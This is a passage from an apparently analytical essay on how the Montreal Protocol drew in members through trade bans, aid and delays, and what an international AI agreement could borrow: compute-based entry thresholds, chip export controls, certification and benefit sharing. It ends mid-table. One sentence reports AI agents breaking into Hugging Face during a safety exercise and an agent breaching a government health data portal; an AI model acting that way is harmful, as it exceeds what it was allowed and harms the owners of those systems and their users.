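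Some details suggest that the export ban, more than the Fund, brought countries in during 1993. The interim Fund had been paying for projects since 1991, so countries did not need to wait until 1993 for money, but the ban only started that year. Dominica, Grenada, Jamaica, Lebanon and Peru joined on 31 March 1993, the last day on which countries outside the Protocol could submit data to claim a provisional exemption from the ban.

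But of the twelve countries that joined in the last quarter of 1992, only El Salvador acted early enough to avoid the ban. Membership begins on the ninetieth day after a country deposits its instrument, so a country had to deposit by 3 October to be a party on 1 January 1993. El Salvador did so on 2 October. Samoa deposited on 21 December and remained a non-party until 21 March. The ban may still have prompted these governments to act, since a few weeks without imports would hardly trouble a country that had some CFCs in storage.

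### What the statistical studies found

Beron and colleagues rejected free riding as an explanation and found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners. They used a correlated probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no decision from a country's characteristics, such as its income. Unlike an ordinary probit model, it allows countries' decisions to be correlated.

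That result is weak evidence against the trade explanation. Article 4 threatened an outsider's trade with all the parties, not just with its main partners. Few suppliers remained outside the treaty by mid-1990, so nearly every outsider faced much the same loss. A model that compares countries can't easily measure the effect of something that applies to all of them.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how much new members raise or lower other countries' gain from joining the Montreal Protocol and two kinds of economic treaty. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join or wait, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Ratification speeds up if new members raise the gain for countries still outside, and slows down if they lower it.

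Suppose membership is worth −6 units to a country in 1988 and its value rises by 1 unit a year. If the country ignores what others do, it becomes willing to join in 1994. If every ten new members add another unit, thirty new members bring that date forward to 1991. But forty governments that each reacted separately to the export ban's deadline would also join close together. Wagner uses simulations to explore what might explain the interaction between countries, but we can't tell from the joining dates alone whether a particular government was thinking about trade, money or its neighbours.

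*Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements* (Werth, Russo and Miessi Sanches, 2024) takes a similar approach, but allows countries to differ, to leave a treaty and to be unsure what they gain when others join. It estimates its model on ratification dates for global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Pooling treaties provides more evidence about bandwagons in general but less about the particular incentives in the Montreal Protocol. The same limit applies to *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023), which finds no statistically significant effect of industrial lobbying on participation and stresses the importance of getting key players to ratify early. The Montreal Protocol secured early ratification by key players, since its threshold could not be met without most of the large consumers.

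Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) provide more direct evidence on trade in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a study of regional trade agreements. They identified 44 that require members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Protocol. Countries in such agreements ratified the Protocol's amendments faster, and even trade agreements without ozone clauses had some effect. The researchers suggest that governments hurried to protect the gains from freer trade.

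This supports the idea that trade can influence ratification, but it provides little evidence about Article 4. The first trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994, when about two-thirds of the Protocol's eventual parties had already joined. Governments keen to sign trade agreements may also be quicker to ratify treaties of every kind.

The effect of the Fund is even harder to isolate. A developing country that qualified for money also qualified for the delay, and it faced the trade bans if it turned down both. Too few countries were near the eligibility limit of 0.3 kilograms per head to compare those just above it with those just below. Bahrain, South Korea and Brunei were near the limit, and they joined in 1990, 1992 and 1993 respectively. Lundberg and colleagues call the shortage of economic research on the Protocol a critical gap.

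### Trade, money or substitutes

Barrett and others who think trade measures mattered most can point to countries that joined with little hope of aid. South Korea is the usual example because of its electronics exports, but its case depends on a threat that the parties later dropped. The cases of Singapore, Malta and the United Arab Emirates don't. Each consumed more than 1 kilogram per head in 1986, so joining meant following the developed countries' timetable with no claim on a fund. All three still joined between December 1988 and December 1989. They relied heavily on trade and had strong reason to keep good relations with their suppliers, although small, rich economies could also absorb the cost of switching more easily than most.

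The argument that money brought countries in rests mainly on the largest developing countries. DeSombre (2000) argues in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that the ten-year delay failed to persuade most developing countries, and that the trade bans could not have persuaded China and India, which made their own CFCs. She credits the Fund with making universal membership possible. China and India had made help a condition of joining, and UNEP's Executive Director told the London meeting that without full agreement on incentives "there could be no meaningful Protocol". One delegation there proposed special assistance for developing countries that had not yet joined.

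Some of DeSombre's evidence is weaker than it looks. Drawing on Benedick, she says that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC-using developing countries to have joined by the London negotiations, which she dates to 1989. That is about right for the start of 1989, but Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil had also joined by the time of the London meeting in June 1990. China took a year to join after the Fund's creation, rather than joining immediately as she says. Brazil acceded in March 1990, not 1992, and the London meeting elected its ambassador as a vice-president.

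Brazil may still have been thinking about money. Joining before the Fund existed does not prove that a country had no interest in aid. Only nine developing countries joined before May 1989, when the Helsinki meeting discussed a fund and set up a working group. Another nineteen joined between then and the London meeting, while governments were still arguing over the fund. Five of the nineteen had signed the Protocol earlier, which suggests that they meant to join regardless. The other fourteen had not, so expected aid could have influenced them, as could the approaching trade bans.

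DeSombre's account of trade also explains how the two tools depended on each other. The ban gave countries without CFC factories an obvious reason to join, but only if they could not buy CFCs from producers outside the treaty. Otherwise, she points out, a separate trading bloc might have formed. China and India could have supplied the whole bloc, since its demand would have been small. If sixty small countries had each imported 100 tonnes a year, their combined 6,000 tonnes would have equalled about 5 per cent of what developing countries produced in 1997.

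By June 1992 both had joined, as had Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and South Korea, which also made CFCs. The surge in new members began a few months later. The money that brought in the big producers therefore probably made the export ban more effective against everyone else, which is another reason why neither explanation is enough on its own.

A third explanation is that countries joined mainly because of substitutes. According to Inside Climate News, many policy experts point out that CFCs had come off patent by the late 1980s and no longer earned DuPont large profits, while replacements might. DeSombre objects that the replacements were not ready. DuPont stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed in 1986, when governments were already negotiating. That year the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, said it saw no fully satisfactory fluorocarbon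 alternatives in the foreseeable future.

In 1988, within months of the Montreal Protocol's signing, companies including DuPont and AT&T announced competitively priced substitutes for CFCs in electronics, food packaging and some other uses. Many of the replacements that followed still cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. Firms could sell them because the treaty guaranteed a market and governments made CFCs more expensive. The American tax on CFC-11 began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995. If CFC-11 cost $0.50 a pound before tax, a substitute at ten times that price would have cost $5.00, less than the 1995 tax alone.

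Dugoua (2021), published more than thirty years after the treaty, describes itself as the first quantitative study of whether the Protocol led to innovation in CFC substitutes. Any such study is complicated by the possibility that companies might have developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret. If they had, we would expect a single burst of patents right after Montreal, as firms protected what they already had, rather than a longer rise as new research produced results.

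Better substitutes made it easier for governments to tighten the limits, and they may have helped persuade some countries to join in 1992 and 1993. But they don't explain well why China and India joined, because both complained that the substitutes were expensive and that foreign companies owned them.

### How unusual the conditions were

All three explanations concern what governments and companies did about the problem. DeSombre adds that the problem itself was easier than most. She does not think it looked easy in advance, because negotiations began when nobody had observed any damage and no replacement was readily available. But several features worked in the treaty's favour:

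- The countries most worried about ozone were also the ones most responsible for destroying it, so they could achieve a great deal by regulating their own industries.
- Some of the main producers of CFCs were also the main developers of substitutes, and could make money from a ban.
- The chemicals were few, mostly man-made and used in a limited range of industrial processes.
- Scientists could settle the main uncertainties fairly quickly.

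These features affected how well the tools worked. A threat to cut off trade is more effective when the countries making it control most of the supply, and a promise to cover all agreed costs is easier to make when the costs come from a limited set of factories. DeSombre contrasts this with climate change, which comes from far more activities and would require much larger payments. She accepts that other treaties could copy parts of the Protocol but warns against assuming those parts would work as well elsewhere.

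DeSombre also thought that the incentives used to bring developing countries in might make it harder to get them to stop using the chemicals, because a country could expand its industry first and be paid to close it later. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The rules at the time allowed this, and the Executive Committee had to stop it. In 1999 Malaysia said it would have to delay its CFC phase-out until more funding was available. When DeSombre wrote, it was still unclear whether the large producers would give up these chemicals, and at what price. They did so roughly on schedule, so she was too pessimistic about CFCs, but developing countries did have the bargaining power she described.

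### Which countries each tool moved

| Countries | When most joined | Most plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rich founding members | 1988 | Their own benefit from protecting ozone, with the threshold as reassurance |
| Early developing members, such as Egypt and Nigeria | 1988 to early 1989 | Joining cost very little because of the delay |
| Trading economies that expected little or no aid, such as Singapore and South Korea | 1989 to 1992 | Access to supplies and export markets |
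| China and India | 1991 and 1992 | The Fund, with the other concessions made in London |
| Small importers, such as Jamaica and Samoa | 1992 to 1994 | The export ban, combined with the delay and aid |
| Countries recovering from war, and some very small ones | 1995 to 2009 | Mainly the removal of obstacles at home |

The United States needed no tool to bring it in because, as Sunstein notes, acting alone was already worthwhile for it. The threshold and the planned starting date mattered more for other countries. Fourteen of the 30 deposits in 1988 came in the second half of December, just before the Protocol was due to take effect.

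The delay is the best explanation for why the first developing countries joined, but like the others, it is incomplete. Uganda signed and ratified on the same day in September 1988, which suggests that its government saw little to lose. Egypt and Kenya also had close ties to UNEP, whose head was Egyptian and whose headquarters were in Nairobi. The delay explains Mexico's decision less well, because DeSombre reports that Mexico showed early interest in following the developed countries' timetable. Mexico sold most of its exports to the United States, so trade may have influenced its decision from the beginning.

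The effects of the tools are hardest to separate for the small importers. The ban threatened their supplies and the delay protected them, so the two together would have been reason enough to join even without the Fund. The ban alone would have been less persuasive, since without the delay a country would have had to give up CFCs soon whether it joined or not. The Fund paid for the office and training that a small government needed to carry out its new duties, which probably made joining easier to defend at home.

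Between 1995 and 2009, 49 countries joined. Neither the bans nor the Fund can explain their timing, because both had been operating for years by then. At least a dozen of these countries had fought wars in the 1990s, including Angola, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Tajikistan. Rwanda joined in October 2001, seven years after the genocide.

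## Entry thresholds and trade restrictions in an AI agreement

The founding countries of the Montreal Protocol wanted to limit CFCs before anyone offered them aid or threatened their trade. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, a few producers made nearly all the chemicals, and companies expected substitutes to become available. An AI agreement could copy the wording of the entry threshold and the trade bans, but both depended on a group of countries that already wanted limits.

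### Who would have to join first

An AI agreement would need both the United States and China, where most frontier AI development is centred, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group, have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Two countries are fewer than the ten parties that made 99 per cent of CFCs, so AI looks easier in this respect.

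But the American lead is short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China's chips seem to lag further. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says they are probably "many years behind". Chinese developers can partly make up for this by renting foreign data centres and finding algorithms that need less compute.

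Every tonne of CFCs that the United States gave up helped the ozone layer whatever other countries did, but a country with a short lead in AI has less reason to act alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause in AI development might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before another country reached the same point. The danger that Scher and colleagues want to avoid could come from any developer, so restraint by one mostly changes which developer gets there first.

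The lack of substitutes for AI is a bigger difference. A refrigerator filled with HFC-134a keeps food as cold as one filled with CFC-12, but the only available substitute for a more capable AI system is another one. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI but ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations that training requires). DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, a Chinese and an American model from 2025, took about four and five times that amount respectively, so a company could not train even those again. They accept that their treaty would mean forgoing beneficial capabilities and giving up the American lead.

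A reliable way to make advanced AI safe would be the nearest thing to a CFC substitute, because developers could then build what the treaty had prohibited. DuPont committed to ending CFC production only after governments had agreed on limits, which gives some hope that a limit on AI might also make safety research more valuable to companies. But ICI had already announced plans for a factory to make the substitute HFC-134a, and nobody has an equivalent candidate for AI safety.

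### Whether the leading states want limits

Scher and colleagues argue that limits would be worthwhile even if the chance of human extinction from AI were only 10 per cent, a figure they say many experts consider about right. A government that accepted this would gain a great deal from an agreement that held, but might gain little by acting alone. An entry threshold suits such a government because it can commit without having to act first.

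It does nothing for a government that thinks limits are a mistake. President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He calls it "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a limit would make the United States less secure as well as cost it money.

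Other Americans disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She said so in response to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves. Recent accidents have also given both governments something concrete to discuss. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

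The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They were to meet again by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

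On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as reported in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

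Trump went further on 20 November and told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI because it "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. The two leaders are due to meet again in December.

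This is less than governments achieved on ozone with the Vienna Convention. The Montreal Protocol followed that convention thirty months later, so modest talks can lead to real limits. McGuire doubts that the current talks will do so soon, because the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even for the incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on.

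### Drafting an Article 16 for AI

Suppose the two governments did decide to negotiate limits. A clause modelled on Article 16 of the Protocol might read:

> This agreement enters into force on 1 January 2028 if at least ten states that together held at least two-thirds of the world's AI compute on 1 January 2027 have ratified it by then. Otherwise, it enters into force ninety days after these conditions are met.

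Compute is easier to count than capability. American export officials use a unit called total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, or 16,000 TPP each. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would count as about 1.6 billion TPP.

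Deciding which country the compute belongs to would be harder. An American company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to a Chinese developer, which would give all three countries a claim to the same chips. Which country is assigned such compute could change China's total a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Chinese companies used 15 units of compute in those proportions, only about 9 would come from chips held legally in China.

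Governments have no agreed count of national compute, so the table below uses illustrative shares of the world total: 60 per cent for the United States, 15 for China, 10 for the European Union's 27 members together, and 15 for everyone else. These shares reflect a large American lead.

| Staying out | Share held by everyone else | Could the agreement start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | No |
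| China | 85% | Yes |
| European Union | 90% | Yes |
| China and the countries outside the EU, except the US | 70% | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States and China | 75% | No, because only two states remain |

The United States could block this agreement alone, which no single member could do in 1987. This does not depend on the exact figures, since any country with more than a third of world compute would have the same veto. China would have no veto even with twice its assumed share. The United States and the EU could start the agreement without China.

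The Montreal Protocol could start without China because China still consumed so little of the substances it controlled. Starting an AI agreement without China would be a bigger problem, because Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders. Raising the entry threshold to 90 per cent of world compute would let China block the agreement from taking effect, but it would give the same power to any other group with more than a tenth of that compute.

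Naming the states that must join would be simpler. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states, and it took effect in 1970. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect. An AI agreement that named only the United States and China would be closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Either country could block it by staying out, but neither is likely to accept serious limits without the other.

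### How quickly the shares would go out of date

Like Article 16, the clause above fixes each country's share at a date before the agreement starts. But compute can grow much faster than CFC use did. Suppose that members start with 70 per cent of world compute and expand it by half each year, while outsiders double theirs:

| Years after the count | Members' compute | Outsiders' compute | Members' share |
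|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 1 | 105 | 60 | 64% |
| 2 | 158 | 120 | 57% |
| 3 | 236 | 240 | 50% |

The members' actual share falls below the two-thirds threshold within a year, although their recorded share still meets it. An annual recount would correct the record, but if the limits lapsed whenever the members' share fell below the threshold, outsiders could end the agreement by building data centres.

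The growth rates are invented, but data centres can be built very quickly. Finke reports that the quickest expansion of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is twelve months. The Protocol took more than fifteen months to enter into force after it was signed, which is long enough for an outsider with enough chips and electricity to complete a large data centre.

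Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw from an AI agreement on four months' notice, so they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The Protocol made leaving much slower. A short notice period might make governments more willing to join, but it would weaken the assurance the threshold is supposed to provide, because each member would know the others could soon leave.

The limits would also become outdated, because developers can train an equally capable model with less compute as algorithms improve. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would reconsider the number at least once a year, and another as often as every couple of months. Even the six months' notice for the Protocol's adjustments is almost as long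 as the gap between American and Chinese models. Scher and colleagues would leave changes to a small council, with the United States and China as its first members.

### What members could withhold

An AI agreement could restrict a wider range of things than the Protocol did, but different countries control them.

| What members could withhold | Who controls much of it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
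| Advanced chips | American designers such as Nvidia, and TSMC's factories in Taiwan | Smuggling |
| Chip-making equipment | Firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Outsiders can develop their own |
| Cloud access | Data-centre owners in many countries | The real customer may be hidden |
| Access to markets | Large importing economies | Most goods show no trace of the AI used to make them |

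The United States already restricts much of this trade. American export rules apply to certain chips made abroad, even after a foreign company has installed them in its own servers. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is the H200, which is in the company's second tier.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, extended them to rented computing power. Its stated aim was to stop companies from evading the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule applies even when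 that company is not the data centre's direct customer, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

Data centres already serving such companies have ninety days to get a licence. If a data centre won't identify its customers, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before shipping anything, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their own exports to the United States, a measure similar to Article 4 of the Protocol.

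The rental limit is too loose for a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format common in training. If 750 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take:

10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days

A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the American limit and reach the proposed treaty's ceiling in less than six weeks.

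These controls show that a government can restrict access to computing power far beyond its borders, but they are poor evidence that it would do so consistently for decades. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The next administration never enforced it and has now repealed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to expand its authority. It adds that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the new rule.

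China can retaliate, too. It makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chip-makers use, and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule earlier in November, then on 24 November extended a pause on its restrictions on exporting gallium and two other minerals to the United States. Losing gallium would raise the cost of enforcement for the United States, which in Barrett's model would make the threat of a trade ban less credible.

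### Certifying countries instead of products

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes using access to markets as well as chips to enforce standards. A new International AI Organization would set the standards and check whether each jurisdiction's regulators enforced them. It would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual companies and models to national authorities. Members would ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods had AI in their supply chains, and could refuse to export specialised chips there. A jurisdiction might have to adopt both bans to be certified itself.

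The idea comes from aviation, where an international organisation audits each country's safety oversight and other governments can refuse flights from a country that performs badly. If Brazil had no certificate, even a careful Brazilian company could lose its European customers, which would give it a reason to press its government for better regulation. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager's group suggests 10²⁴ FLOP as the threshold for oversight, the same level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training altogether.

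The import ban would face the same problem that prevented the Protocol from restricting goods made with CFCs. An inspector could find an AI model inside a robot, but could not tell from a car whether engineers had used AI to design it. Customs officers could instead use the country of origin to block every product that might have involved AI. As more companies use AI, this would cover most manufactured goods, and members might not accept the cost to their own consumers.

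One clear advantage of certifying jurisdictions is that it could include Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. An AI agreement with the Protocol's membership rule would leave Taiwan out. China would probably resist any wording that treated Taiwan as a state, but "jurisdiction" at least avoids calling it one.

### How Scher and colleagues would treat outsiders

Scher and colleagues rely on the combined power of the United States and China. The coalition they propose would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rental rule starts at about 47 times as many chips.

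The coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would deny outsiders both chips and the inputs for making them. It could add sanctions and visa bans and, if those measures failed, disrupt a project to build superintelligence. The Protocol gave parties no comparable authority to interfere with an outsider's factories.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join once the United States and China lead the coalition. The ozone case partly supports this, because the rush of new members began after most of the big CFC producers had joined and few outside suppliers remained. A country that imports its AI chips would be in a similar position to Jamaica or Samoa in 1992. But small importers of CFCs also got a ten-year delay in complying with the controls.

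### Objections to using chips as leverage

China already lacks access to the best American chips, so a treaty can't threaten to take them away. Suppose unrestricted access would be worth 10 units a year to China, and existing controls already deny it 8 of those. If a treaty banned the remaining sales to non-members, China would lose only 2 units a year by staying out. If the treaty also let members buy the best chips, joining would be worth the full 10. But the United States would then have to sell China the chips it now withholds for security reasons.

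Monitoring might make such a sale acceptable. Scher and colleagues want controls built into the chips to help show whether an owner is running an existing model or training a new one. The United States could then sell chips for running existing models while still restricting sales for training. The politics are less promising. According to WGCU, Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept selling it none at all.

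The objection is weaker for the five countries that have just become subject to licensing. BIS reviews their applications case by case and considers how well each country controls its own exports. A treaty could replace that discretion with a rule that only members can buy chips without a licence. Malaysia or Brazil would benefit immediately from joining, and if their inspectors were reliable, the United States would give up little that it wanted to keep.

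AI models are also far easier to move than the chips. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy can duplicate and send abroad in hours. An outsider with a copied model can keep using it, whereas a developing country that lost its supply of CFC-12 soon ran out. The repeal of the Biden-era rule also removed the American export control on model weights. Once a company has released its weights publicly, they cannot be recalled through export rules.

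Model weights can't be used without chips, but running one copy takes far fewer chips than serving millions of people. Even the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could run many existing models. A ban on chip exports would limit how widely an outsider could use AI and how quickly it could train better models, but it could not keep existing capabilities out of the country. To prevent a single dangerous use, members would also need to stop the weights from leaking.

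Trade restrictions can also encourage the production they are meant to prevent. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators widely believe more American curbs will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Trump made the same point about chips, saying "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent has seen few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry. South Korea is a small precedent, since it increased its production of ozone-depleting chemicals before joining the Protocol, though it still joined to protect its exports.

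The forecast that China would get nearly 40 per cent of its advanced compute from foreign rentals and smuggling suggests that its companies still needed chips they could not make or buy legally, even if the country wanted to be self-sufficient. Cutting off both routes would hurt for some years, but the leverage would probably shrink as Chinese factories improved. A government that wanted to trade access to chips for limits on AI would therefore do better to offer the exchange early than to keep tightening controls first.

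China's ability to supply others matters as much as its own needs. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. If it stayed outside an agreement, it could offer those partners models and eventually chips, much as DeSombre thought China and India could have supplied a separate market for CFCs. If it joined, few countries would have another source of advanced AI, and losing access to members' chips would be a much more serious threat. Trade bans could then help bring in the importing countries, but the Protocol's bans alone were not enough to bring in China.

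## Payments and delayed schedules in an AI agreement

China and India refused to join until they were promised money and technology as well as the ten-year delay. An AI agreement could also offer money, technology and extra time, but a fund can only cover costs that someone can estimate, and extra time is safe only for countries that could do little harm during it.

### Costs that a fund could cover

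The incremental cost of complying with an AI agreement depends on what it requires. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is a good test because its requirements are specific. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored facilities that hold any group of more than 16 H100s.

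A hypothetical middle-income country has 2,000 H100s in a national data centre and 40 at each of ten universities. None of these sites trains anything near the limit. To comply, the government moves the universities' chips to the national centre, secures the building and hires twelve people to inspect data centres and test models.

| Item | Cost over three years ($m) |
|---|---|
| Moving 400 chips and giving the universities remote access | 2.0 |
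| Cameras, seals and rooms for inspectors | 3.0 |
| Protection against theft of chips and model weights | 5.0 |
| Twelve staff at $150,000 a year | 5.4 |
| Rent and electricity saved at the universities | −1.4 |
| Incremental cost | 14.0 |

An auditor could check every line against an invoice or payroll record. The total comes to about $5,800 per chip, a little under a fifth of the 2025 price of an H100. A fund could set a ceiling per chip, much as the ozone fund set one per kilogram.

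Converting a data centre built for training would cause more argument. Suppose its owner earns $170 million a year from a developer whose training runs become illegal, and could earn $140 million from companies that only run existing models. The owner would lose $30 million a year, so it could claim $90 million if the chips have three useful years left, or $150 million if it insists they have five. Owners of CFC plants made the same kind of claim, but chips go out of date sooner than chemical plants, so the range of possible claims is narrower.

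Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. If a country had 50 of them and paid each $200,000 a year to work on something else, it would spend $30 million over three years, more than twice the cost of monitoring its chips.

### Losses that money can't settle

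A country that accepts the limit also gives up whatever more capable AI would have added to its economy. Economists disagree widely about how much that is, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some expect a modest effect on growth, while others think governments should plan for automation that greatly speeds up growth within a decade.

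For a country with a $500 billion economy that would otherwise stay the same size, the loss over ten years would be:

| Extra growth per year from more capable AI | Output lost over ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $28 billion |
| 1 percentage point | $283 billion |
| 3 percentage points | $904 billion |

Even the lowest figure is almost eight times the total the Multilateral Fund paid out in grants in more than thirty years. The highest is over thirty times the lowest, and no auditor could choose between them, because the models in question would never exist. The fund could price a compressor for HFC-134a because someone was selling one. The donors would also have the same kind of losses, and probably larger ones.

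Military advantage is harder still. Imagine that a government's generals believe frontier AI would reduce the chance of losing a war in the next ten years from 10 per cent to 6. If they put the cost of defeat at $1 trillion, the advantage is worth:

0.04 × $1 trillion = $40 billion

If they put it at $20 trillion, the answer is $800 billion. The government could claim $40 billion or $800 billion and refuse, on grounds of secrecy, to show how it reached the figure. A rival would be foolish to pay, since the recipient could spend the money on missiles.

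If the rival accepts the same limit, though, much of the loss disappears, because part of the reason for wanting frontier AI was that the rival might have it. Each government then needs evidence that the other is complying. Inspectors and monitored data centres can provide some of it, and a fund can pay for them.

### What leading states could share

Since money can't replace frontier AI, many proposals would give other countries a share of what AI produces. Dennis and colleagues call this benefit sharing and sort it into three forms:

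- resources for developing AI, such as compute, data, trained people and knowledge of training methods
- access to finished systems, through applications, open models or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers use a model that stays on the developer's computers
- money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them

Dennis and colleagues also describe three motives for sharing AI's benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI on their own terms. The third motive is geopolitical and includes winning allies and export markets and persuading countries to accept common safety standards. A development agency would help a poor country whether or not that country joined an agreement, so only the geopolitical motive gives a donor much reason to make benefits conditional on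 joining. Dennis and colleagues compare a conditional offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology.

Benefits might also discourage a country from racing to build dangerous systems, but sharing technology could have the opposite effect. Suppose a lagging country has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs 15. Its expected winnings are only 10, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises the chance to 25 per cent, the expected winnings rise to 25 and competing becomes worthwhile. If the leader also promises 20 to any country that doesn't compete, staying out is better again, because competing yields only 25 − 15 = 10. The promise works only if the lagging country believes the winner will keep it.

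Other proposals focus on who would get access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train a frontier model in a data centre secure against foreign spies. People in participating countries could use the model through a central API, or the project could transfer it to a licensed company in each country to offer access locally. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would instead commit its parties to work in good faith to distribute AI's benefits globally.

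*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025), published by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, combines redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety". That condition restricts what countries share and how, rather than requiring recipients to join a treaty. The UN has also proposed a global fund, in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

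| Proposal | What countries would receive | Must they join an agreement? |
|---|---|---|
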